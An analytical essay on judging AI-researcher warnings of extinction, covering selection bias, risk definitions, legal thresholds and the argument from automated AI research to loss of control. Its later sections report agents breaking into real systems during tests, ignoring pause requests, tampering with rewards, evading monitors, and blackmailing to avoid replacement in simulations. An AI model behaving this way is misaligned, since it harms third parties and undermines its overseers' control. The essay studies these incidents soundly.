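Researchers who resign in protest are likely to be more worried than their average colleague, since less worried people have less reason to leave. An outsider who listens only to them will probably overestimate the concern inside a lab. Listening only to the remaining staff will probably lead to an underestimate, because the most worried may already have left, and those who stay have salaries, shares and friends at the company that make it more comfortable to believe the work is safe.

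Constantin reports Marks's observation that more senior employees are generally more concerned, although they presumably own the most shares. Perhaps owning shares reduces concern less than one would expect, or perhaps senior people know something alarming. But Anthropic's founders started the company because they were worried about AI, and they hired people who agreed with them, which could explain the pattern even if neither is true.

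Bayes' rule shows how much selection matters. Under this rule, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a lab is hiding a serious safety failing, and a researcher then resigns in public protest.

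If that researcher was three times as likely to resign loudly when the lab was hiding something as when it wasn't, the odds become 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. But if the researcher had feared AI for years and would probably have resigned loudly at some point anyway, the ratio might be only 1.2. The odds would then become 1.2 to 9, and the probability would rise from 10% to about 12%. These numbers are invented, but Goertzel's question about what Coxon believed before he joined is worth asking, whatever one thinks of Goertzel's tone, because the answer affects how much the resignation should change the estimate.

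A high ratio is plausible when the researcher worked close to the alleged failing, had not previously been alarmed and gave up something valuable to speak. Robinson worked close to the alleged failing, since he ran the safety reports, but he mainly criticised a practice that OpenAI describes openly. Coxon gave up something valuable to speak, but his ratio should be close to 1 on whether Anthropic is hiding a failing, since he reported seeing none.

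The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the assessor is considering a particular researcher or only the fact that somebody resigned. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, each with a one in 1,000 chance of resigning loudly in a given year when nothing is wrong. We should expect about five loud resignations a year, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. If a hidden failing tripled everyone's chance of resigning, the chance of at least one would rise to almost 100%. So learning only that someone has quit in alarm should leave the assessor's 10% practically unchanged. Fifteen such resignations in a year would be much stronger evidence, provided that the researchers had not simply persuaded one another, and so would a single resignation by someone who had always defended the company.

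## Defining the harm the warning is about

A resignation can only be evidence for a particular claim, but many warnings don't specify what harm the researcher has in mind. "AI risk" can mean a hospital losing its records, a pandemic, a permanent dictatorship or the death of everyone. Two people can argue about it without noticing that one means cyberattacks and the other means extinction.

Lambert sees this as a major problem in discussions of AI safety, and compares "existential risk" with "AGI", a term he also considers close to meaningless. He dismisses complete extinction, but he thinks AI-caused disasters, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, are worth debating, and that ignoring them because none has happened yet would be harmful. Because his view depends entirely on the event, a pollster who asked him whether he worried about "AI risk" would learn almost nothing from the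 answer. He gives Hubinger credit for at least naming a specific outcome by writing "kill all humans".

### Extinction and existential risk

Human extinction is the easiest of these harms to define, but causing it would take more than people tend to imagine. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) writes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, overcome our attempts to respond, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. He cites an estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, but he thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

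*Existential risk* is a wider term. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied it to any risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. The curtailment must be permanent, so Bostrom classed a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade as an endurable disaster, however horrible, from which humanity could eventually recover. The philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, is a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

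An existential catastrophe could leave billions of people alive. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives three examples: a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently shrinks the population the Earth can support.

Human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe. Greaves points out that another species, or an AI, could replace humans and have the intelligence and capacity for well-being that made humans special. She argues that this need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view. Most readers of Coxon's thread would not be reassured by that. When he wrote that AI could "kill us all", he was writing about people now alive, so a reporter who paraphrases this as "existential risk" replaces a fairly clear claim with a less clear one.

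The wider term, "existential catastrophe," is also harder to check, because it may take centuries to find out whether a disaster is permanent. Suppose a dictator used AI to take over the world in 2029. Observers in 2030 could see the takeover and might call it an existential catastrophe, but they could not know whether the regime would last. If it fell in 2045, they would have been wrong.

### "Similarly bad outcomes" and "doom"

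Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". In a blog post titled *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026) found the phrase grimly funny and asked what outcomes could be similarly bad.

The philosopher Greaves suggests that an existential catastrophe could be any event about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. Marks probably meant something like this, and the wording is common in the field. For example, according to Fortune, a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers asked about extinction or "similarly severe outcomes".

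But this test depends on the values of the person applying it. One person might consider a permanent worldwide dictatorship worse than extinction, while another might think life under it would still be worth living, so they could watch the same events and disagree about whether Marks had been right. Greaves adds that the comparison doesn't work for anyone who doubts that extinction would be enormously bad. A legislator's aide who wants to rely on Marks's sentence should ask him to name a few outcomes he would include.

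*P(doom)* is an informal name for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and people often give the number without describing the catastrophe. Axios calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths, including criminals or terrorists using AI to make weapons and AI systems escaping human control. The figures in the Axios article are for different outcomes. Hubinger gave more than 10% for human extinction within a decade, whereas Amodei gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that most people would survive. Axios reports Hinton's range of 10% to 20% as the probability of human extinction, but other accounts report the same range for an AI-driven catastrophe.

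Ranking these people from least to most worried would be a mistake, because they were not answering the same question. The numbers do limit each other in one direction. Every extinction is also a case of things going really badly, so for any one person and any one period

P(extinction) ≤ P(things go really badly)

Amodei's 25% is therefore the highest probability he could consistently give to extinction. His actual figure could be far lower, and nobody can work it out from the 25%.

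Coxon told Axios that the word "doom" is "kind of silly". He preferred to say that serious leaders in the industry are on record as expecting "the potential for human extinction". That wording identifies the event but is still imprecise, because expecting extinction is different from thinking it possible.

Christiano's statement is more careful. He expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and that "most people could die" if that happens. A headline calling this a prediction of extinction would be wrong, because the loss of control is conditional, the deaths are only a possibility, and "most people" is not everyone.

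### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Benthall, who supports regulating AI, suggests a more systematic way to find out what a warning leaves unclear. He uses a formula that is standard in planning for natural disasters:

R = H × E × V

The risk, *R*, is *H* × *E* × *V*. The hazard, *H*, is the probability of the dangerous event. The exposure, *E*, is the value of what the event could damage, and the vulnerability, *V*, is roughly the share of that value it would destroy. Suppose a town has a 1% chance of a serious flood each year, its houses are worth $200 million, and a flood would destroy 30% of their value. The risk is 0.01 × $200 million × 0.3, or $600,000 a year. The town can reduce it by diverting the river (which lowers *H*), building elsewhere (*E*) or raising the houses on stilts (*V*).

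Coxon's thread specifies only the exposure. "Us all" means everyone alive, and he gives a rough date. For the hazard, he describes self-improving systems that gain power, but he does not say what would lead one to kill people or how likely that is. He says nothing about vulnerability, such as how an AI system would reach people on remote islands or why armies and public health services would fail to stop it. The exposure makes his sentence frightening, but every extinction warning has the same exposure, so it cannot help an assessor tell a good warning from a bad one.

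Robinson's scenario of AI agents that act like tireless ransomware gangs is smaller, but someone could estimate its hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is a familiar type of attack. The exposure is the patients in hospitals that depend on computers. A hospital administrator could assess the vulnerability by finding out how long the wards can run on paper and whether the backups are offline.

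"AI" is too broad a name for a hazard because it includes spam filters. Benthall credits Newport with a better description: agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, that work for long periods without supervision and have dangerous tools. He still wants to know how long the agents work and how dangerous the tools are. A regulator would know what to look for if the answer were, for example, "an agent that can run for a week with access to a laboratory's ordering system."

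The formula is weak for extinction risks because it produces an average. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people and a certainty of killing 80 million both come to 80 million expected deaths, but only the first threatens extinction. The two cases differ even more if the exposure includes future generations. Benthall's version counts all the human life that could exist until the sun burns out, and with an exposure that large, even a tiny probability produces an enormous risk. A speaker who counts people not yet born should say so, because listeners who count only the living will reach very different conclusions from the same probability.

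### Whether AI is the hazard or a contributor to it

Benthall also doubts that AI is the right thing to be afraid of. In one common scenario, somebody uses AI to design a supervirus that kills everyone. In another, a swarm of rogue AI agents sets off nuclear weapons. The direct hazards are the virus and the weapons, and AI researchers have not established whether either could wipe out humanity. He finds it odd that these stories lead to alarm about AI rather than demands for nuclear disarmament or more epidemiology. He argues that if a supervirus is possible at all, somebody might invent it without AI a little later.

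Benthall is right about who has the expertise, but "a little later" could matter a great deal. If AI brought a supervirus forward by ten years, the world would have ten fewer years to develop vaccines and better surveillance. AI could also increase the number of people able to make one. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that advances in biology already mean dangerous projects need less money, skill and equipment, which might eventually put a global catastrophe within reach of a small group. Few groups would want that, but the Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan tried to turn anthrax into a weapon. In Benthall's formula, a technology that gives more such groups the means to attack raises *H*, even though the virus is the direct cause of death.

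His objection works less well against *loss of control*, which here means a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. If a system in this state were working against people and planned to use a virus, a vaccine would stop the virus, but the system could then try something else, as a human enemy would. One way to decide whether AI is the hazard in a scenario is to imagine it without the weapon. If the danger disappears, the weapon was the main hazard, but if the AI system would look for another weapon, the system itself is a hazard.

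ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe, and the one he links most directly to extinction is a very capable system whose aims differ from ours. The other two are more destructive warfare and the faster development of dangerous technologies such as engineered viruses. A system with different aims might treat human oversight as an obstacle. It might also transform the environment on a huge scale and kill everyone through indifference rather than hostility. Defining this harm doesn't establish whether real systems would behave this way, which requires separate evidence.

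Losing control is also different from dying. Benthall discusses Hinton's remark that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the "apex intelligence" should ask a chicken. Chickens greatly outnumber people, so the comparison suits domination better than extinction. Benthall therefore treats domination as a separate risk, since people could lose their power over the future and still be alive. Domination might well count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, but it would not make Coxon's sentence true.

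Benthall then asks how vulnerable humanity is to domination. He suggests studying how well past attempts by some humans to dominate others have worked, whether people could sabotage a hostile AI system's supply of energy and components, and who would pay its running costs. These are good questions to ask a researcher who warns about loss of control, and they can all be answered without secret information.

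### Thresholds in laws and company policies

Regulators and companies need definitions that a lawyer or an engineer can apply. They usually use the term *catastrophic risk*, which means a risk of very large harm that may fall far short of extinction. Besides its figures of 50 people and $1 billion, the definition in California's SB 53 requires that the risk be foreseeable and material, and that the company's frontier model "materially contribute" to the harm. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading the control of its developer or user.

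The table compares this with other definitions in use. Companies revise their frameworks often, so anyone who quotes one should check for a newer version.

| Document | Date | Harm it covers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
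| New York's RAISE Act, final version | Signed 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 |
| European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Systemic risks, including loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No number of deaths |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | April 2025 version | Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
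| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | First version, September 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, given as examples |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | September 2025 version | Severe harm, judged by the dangerous capabilities a model has | No number of deaths |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | October 2026 | Foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
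| International AI Safety Report 2026 | February 2026 | Loss of control: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | No number of deaths |

These thresholds are all far below extinction, which would kill a little over 8 billion people, at least 160 million times California's figure. Academic definitions of a global catastrophe fall in between. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one that starts at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another that starts at 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. A company's "catastrophic risk assessment" therefore may not examine anything like the outcome Coxon fears. The thresholds also differ enough that an attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under Californian law but fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

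Low thresholds make sense for a law. Legislators want companies to take precautions long before millions of people are in danger, and a court can easily apply a threshold of 50 people. But 50 is an arbitrary number. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 used 100. New York's law changed too, so older summaries of it are now misleading. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gave its threshold as at least 100 deaths. The governor signed the final version three months later, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that it shares California's definition of catastrophic risk.

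Summaries can also misstate what a definition covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the deaths, the help with weapons and the evasion of control as if each alone made a risk catastrophic. Under the law, a model that escapes its developer's control creates a catastrophic risk only if the escape could contribute to deaths, injuries or damage on the required scale. A reporter who relied on the summary could wrongly say that a harmless escape meets the law's definition.

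Two documents can use the same number and still cover different risks. Anthropic's draft bill, as described in Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), repeats California's figures but would let the government block a model only when the danger is imminent. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the company plans to revise parts of the draft. Four months earlier, Anthropic (2026) proposed a definition in line with SB 53, without the word "imminent". Anthropic also wanted companies to report any loss of control of a model that caused even one injury. An assessor needs to know what each definition is for, because one injury is a sensible threshold for filing a report but would be a strange one for banning a model.

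Sources also describe loss of control differently. A model that escapes its test environment for an afternoon has evaded its developer's control, but if staff can still switch it off, they have not lost control in the International AI Safety Report's sense. Someone who cites such an escape as proof that "loss of control is already happening" may be right under SB 53's wording but not under the report's.

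### One sentence under three definitions

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". To test whether that belief is true, an assessor first has to choose a date. Many people would end the decade on 31 December 2029, but most headlines used 2030, so the later date is more generous to the prediction. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs until September 2036, so he could agree with Coxon about the danger and still expect humanity to survive into 2031.

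The versions below say "will" because no event can refute a claim that something "could" happen. Coxon's claim was weaker, and a speaker who also wants to claim less can add a probability to any version.

| Definition | The claim written out | What would make it true | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | By 31 December 2030, AI will have killed virtually everyone and left no group able to sustain itself and reproduce | No such group remains, and AI was the cause | Such groups exist on 1 January 2031, or humanity died out for reasons unrelated to AI |
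| Existential catastrophe, as Ord defines it | By 31 December 2030, AI will have destroyed humanity's long-term potential | Extinction, a collapse from which people never recover, or permanent rule by an AI system or by a dictator who relies on one | No such event has happened by that date, or people later recover from it |
| Catastrophe at the SB 53 threshold | By 31 December 2030, a frontier model will have materially contributed, in one incident and in a way the law lists, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage | Investigators trace harm on that scale to the model | No incident reaches either figure, or investigators find that the model made no material difference |

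The version based on SB 53 is the easiest to settle, but it is not what Coxon wrote. If an AI-assisted attack killed 60 people in 2028, many commentators would probably say the attack had proved him right. It would confirm only the SB 53 version, which plenty of people who reject his warning would also accept. Sceptics could make the opposite mistake in January 2031 by treating humanity's survival as proof that the labs had been safe all along.

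Davila Montenegro (2026) makes the same objection in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, arguing that evidence that an AI system could contribute to a major cyberattack cannot, by itself, establish the probability of extinction. A date adds further steps, each of which needs its own argument. AI systems might have dangerous capabilities by 2030, but for everyone to be dead by then, somebody would also have to deploy the systems, and the systems would have to defeat every safeguard and eliminate humanity in the time left.

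Writing a claim out in this way makes it testable, but not more likely to be true. That applies to the extinction version in the table, which is more precise than anything in Coxon's thread. Precise figures can mislead because they look like the results of a calculation even when they aren't. California's legislators changed 100 people to 50 while drafting a bill, and Coxon took "the end of the decade" from what his colleagues believe.

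## Testing the route from today's systems to the harm

Someone who says that AI will kill everyone by 2030 should be able to explain how that would happen. Coxon's thread doesn't, and neither do most resignation warnings. They rely on an argument so familiar in the field that people rarely write it out. It has five steps:

1. AI systems speed up AI research, and eventually do it without people.
2. AI systems therefore become far more capable than people.
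3. The aims of these systems are not reliably the ones their makers intended.
4. People lose control of the systems.
5. Most people die, or all of them.

### Two versions of the argument

Paul Christiano published the best short account of this route the day after Coxon resigned. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that AI could fully automate AI research in several months to several years. Automated researchers would then improve the methods that produce automated researchers. He thinks this loop might produce more progress in algorithms within six months than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. Meanwhile, companies train AI agents to maximize reward, which could give the agents a motive to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done.

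The argument ends with his two conditional sentences about superintelligence. He expects a permanent loss of control if alignment doesn't become more robust, but says only that most people "could" die afterwards, so he seems much surer of the loss of control than of the deaths. A critic could accept both sentences and still think that nobody will build superintelligence soon, or that alignment will improve in time.

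Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a longer and far more confident version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. In their account, engineers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training rewards useful behaviour, but it doesn't determine which goals a system will pursue once it has other options. A superintelligence would therefore probably pursue goals that have little to do with human welfare, and would use the planet's energy and materials to achieve them.

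The argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't depend on how people arrive at superintelligence. If AI turned out to be bad at AI research, they could still expect the disaster, but later. Anyone who predicts it by 2030 would lose the main reason for that date.

### AI systems that do AI research

The best-known measurements come from METR, whose paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For the best public models, it was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The figure doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would pass a working month, about 170 hours, around September 2027.

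These figures come mostly from software tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR also tried tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Writing code quickly isn't enough to replace a research team, because a system must also be able to tell which experiments are worth running.

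*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a second line of evidence, from a small METR team that spent 11 weeks reviewing data inside Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other labs.

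Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and says those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

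Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The October measurements are better evidence than an interview remark, but the two are hard to reconcile, and a reporter should ask Google what changed.

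In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested invention directly by asking two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method.

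AI systems can take over whole stages of the work, though. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller OpenAI model from a fairly vague instruction. Anthropic said in June that nobody had yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. It also said that people now made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Those few decisions may be the ones that matter most, so the low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the work is almost fully automated.

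AI is probably speeding up AI research at some labs, mainly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. It is much less clear whether AI can soon do the rest of the research.

### Whether faster research leads to superintelligence

Suppose AI does take over AI research. Progress might then accelerate until it produces superintelligence, or it might speed up for a while and level off. A simple model shows what decides between them. Let the first round of improvement take *T* months, and let each later round take *k* times as long as the one before. If *k* is less than 1, even an endless series of rounds finishes in a limited time:

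T + Tk + Tk² + … = T / (1 − k)

If the first round of improvement takes 12 months and each later round takes *k* times as long as the one before, then with a *k* of 0.5 all the rounds together take 24 months. With a *k* of 1.1, the tenth round alone takes about 28 months. Physical limits would stop any real process from fitting endless improvements into two years, but the model explains how two people can agree that AI is speeding up research today and disagree completely about superintelligence. Better AI researchers lower *k*, while harder remaining problems and a shortage of chips for experiments raise it.

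In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. Anthropic apparently doubled its pace without running out of computing power for experiments, which counts against economists who expected that limit to hold back progress immediately. It could still do so later. Some new methods may also work only in much larger training runs, which automated researchers could not speed up just by thinking faster. Davidson calls an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

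Lambert's "lossy self-improvement" objection applies here. He describes today's models as superhuman at pursuing goals in mathematics and software, but badly limited in intuition and creativity. He expects AI agents to reveal more fields where AI is superhuman without fixing those limits. He sees self-improvement mainly as a way to use more computing power on the recipe for a model rather than on the training run, and he expects much smaller gains from it than people at the labs do.

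METR's judgment tasks and Epoch AI's experiment both support Lambert's objection. But Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Lambert wrote two months before METR published that assessment. His objection now seems a stronger reason to doubt superintelligence than to expect a slowdown in 2027.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He thinks the labs avoid this difficulty by claiming that their models will work out the method themselves, an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s.

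Newport is right that this leaves out the middle step of the argument. The age of the idea proves nothing either way, since people imagined flying machines for centuries before anyone built one. His confidence about what language models can't lead to is also risky. Two days before he wrote, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, which few people would have predicted from a chatbot a few years earlier. But that result was in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, so it doesn't resolve his doubts about other kinds of thinking.

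### Whether the systems' aims are the intended ones

Until 2026, most evidence on this question came from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, gave them business goals and access to email, and then had the company either threaten to replace them or adopt goals that conflicted with theirs. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when nothing else would protect their position or their goal. Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave few other options, and it knew of no such case in real use.

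The models may also have identified the scenario as a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in under 7% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. A simulation can therefore make a model look better behaved than it is. The 2026 incidents are valuable evidence because the systems under attack were real.

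#### OpenAI's incident

OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking ability. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the behaviour misaligned and the incident a "warning shot".

The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Some agents wrote that attacking another company was probably unauthorised, but continued. Many already had the answer but kept attacking for days, without improving their scores, because they mistakenly concluded that the grader required more.

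Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. This was the closest the incident came to the power-seeking that Christiano worries about, because access is useful for almost any goal. But the group hardly acted as a single agent, since its members got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause.

#### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

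OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations while attempting hacking exercises against fictional targets. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises.

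Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, judged this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company reasoned that the models had followed their instructions under a false belief, that good exercises often include realistic targets, and that no model had pursued a goal of its own. The newest of the three models had stopped when it identified its target as real. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both the faulty set-up and the models' behaviour.

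In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was misaligned. Its July verdict had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Researchers had since tested whether that belief explained the models' behaviour by rerunning Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, from various points in the incident and making it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

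The researchers also showed separate copies of the model what it had seen during the incident, one piece at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The original model's reasoning seems to have favored whichever interpretation let it continue. Anthropic called this "biased reasoning", and called the willingness to do harm to complete a task "recklessness". Anthropic also conceded that it should not have used Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

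The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model attacked much less often. In July, Anthropic had cited the model that stopped by itself as grounds for optimism, but that model usually kept attacking in reruns.

Given this reversal, an assessor should treat a company's first account of its own incident with some suspicion, even when the company is being fairly open. An assessor should also treat a model's written reasoning as evidence about its aims, but not as proof.

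#### What the incidents establish

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a further case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests. With four companies involved, the incidents are hard to blame on one careless team.

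Anthropic also tested a possible cause by training a model on 80 flawed exercises in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. This supports Christiano's claim that training for reward can produce dangerous aims, and suggests that better training can reduce them.

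The incidents are strong evidence that developers can't yet rely on their models to have the intended aims. They are only weak evidence that any model has the goal of taking over, since Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always wrote first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the lower rate may not carry over to the real world.

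Still, a system can be dangerous without seeking power for its own sake. An agent that will harm strangers to pass a test could do far more damage if it were more capable.

### Whether people would lose control

People regained control in all of these incidents, though sometimes slowly. OpenAI's agents began communicating without permission in May, and a team noticed some of this late that month. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how serious it was, and the company uncovered the full activity only after an alert on 19 July. It then quarantined the model mainly responsible. Anthropic's fourth case occurred in January, and the company found it in August.

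Many security specialists see a familiar problem. In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026), Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits says that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". He thinks better security practice may be an easier place to start than alignment, though he won't predict the future. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, says AI agents differ from human attackers because humans have to sleep, whereas 10,000 agents working together will eventually find a way in.

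Newport objects that only unsupervised agents with dangerous tools behave like this, and says the companies could stop building them with almost no loss of revenue. He contrasts them with ordinary coding agents, citing an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of interactions that found no severe incident. This is a fair point about the summer's events, since the labs had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. But customers also want agents that work for days without supervision, so the companies may find the distinction harder to maintain than Newport suggests.

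Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins. Its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. This failure is more troubling than the break-ins, because people plan to oversee more capable systems partly with monitors like this one, and a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Mythos 5.

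Christiano is pessimistic about the current plan. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that labs' methods for assessing risk are probably too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong. Slowing down then would also be painful, because somebody could steal the system or the techniques behind it. He doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The remaining option is the plan Marks described, in which AI systems solve the problem.

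The specialists and Christiano disagree less than it appears. Defenders can treat rogue agents as another kind of intruder as long as the defenders, who will have AI of their own, are roughly as capable as the agents. Experience with human hackers would be a poor guide if one system became far more capable than everything on the defenders' side. Dinaburg can therefore be right about the present even if Christiano is right about superintelligence.

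### From losing control to extinction

Marcus disputes the last step, from hostile superintelligence to extinction. He says that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged, one would still have to explain how this leads to the death of every human being, and that he has never seen anyone do so with nuance. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt but finds that part of it weak. He thinks people who predict doom underestimate humanity and know very little about how wars work.

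Research on extinction supports him up to a point. ÓhÉigeartaigh says he knows of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. By one estimate, the diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population, yet the survivors have millions of descendants today. Scientists also disagree about how badly the smoke from a nuclear war would damage harvests.

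Specialists worry more about engineered organisms. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms that might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that if a pathogen did contribute to extinction, it would most plausibly do so alongside other causes.

Most of this research concerns accidents, natural hazards and human attackers. A virus can't deliberately target the people it missed, and a human attacker usually wants somebody to survive. A hostile superintelligence might combine several methods and keep attacking, and it would not need air or food. The research therefore shows that extinction is difficult to cause, but not that a much more capable adversary would fail.

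A system that had taken control might also have no reason to kill people who could no longer threaten it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would want the resources people live on, and ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a similar danger from indifference. This account is coherent, but it assumes that the system has very large material ambitions and practically no concern for people, which is a stronger assumption than that its aims are unreliable. Christiano's claim that "most people could die" requires weaker assumptions.

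### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

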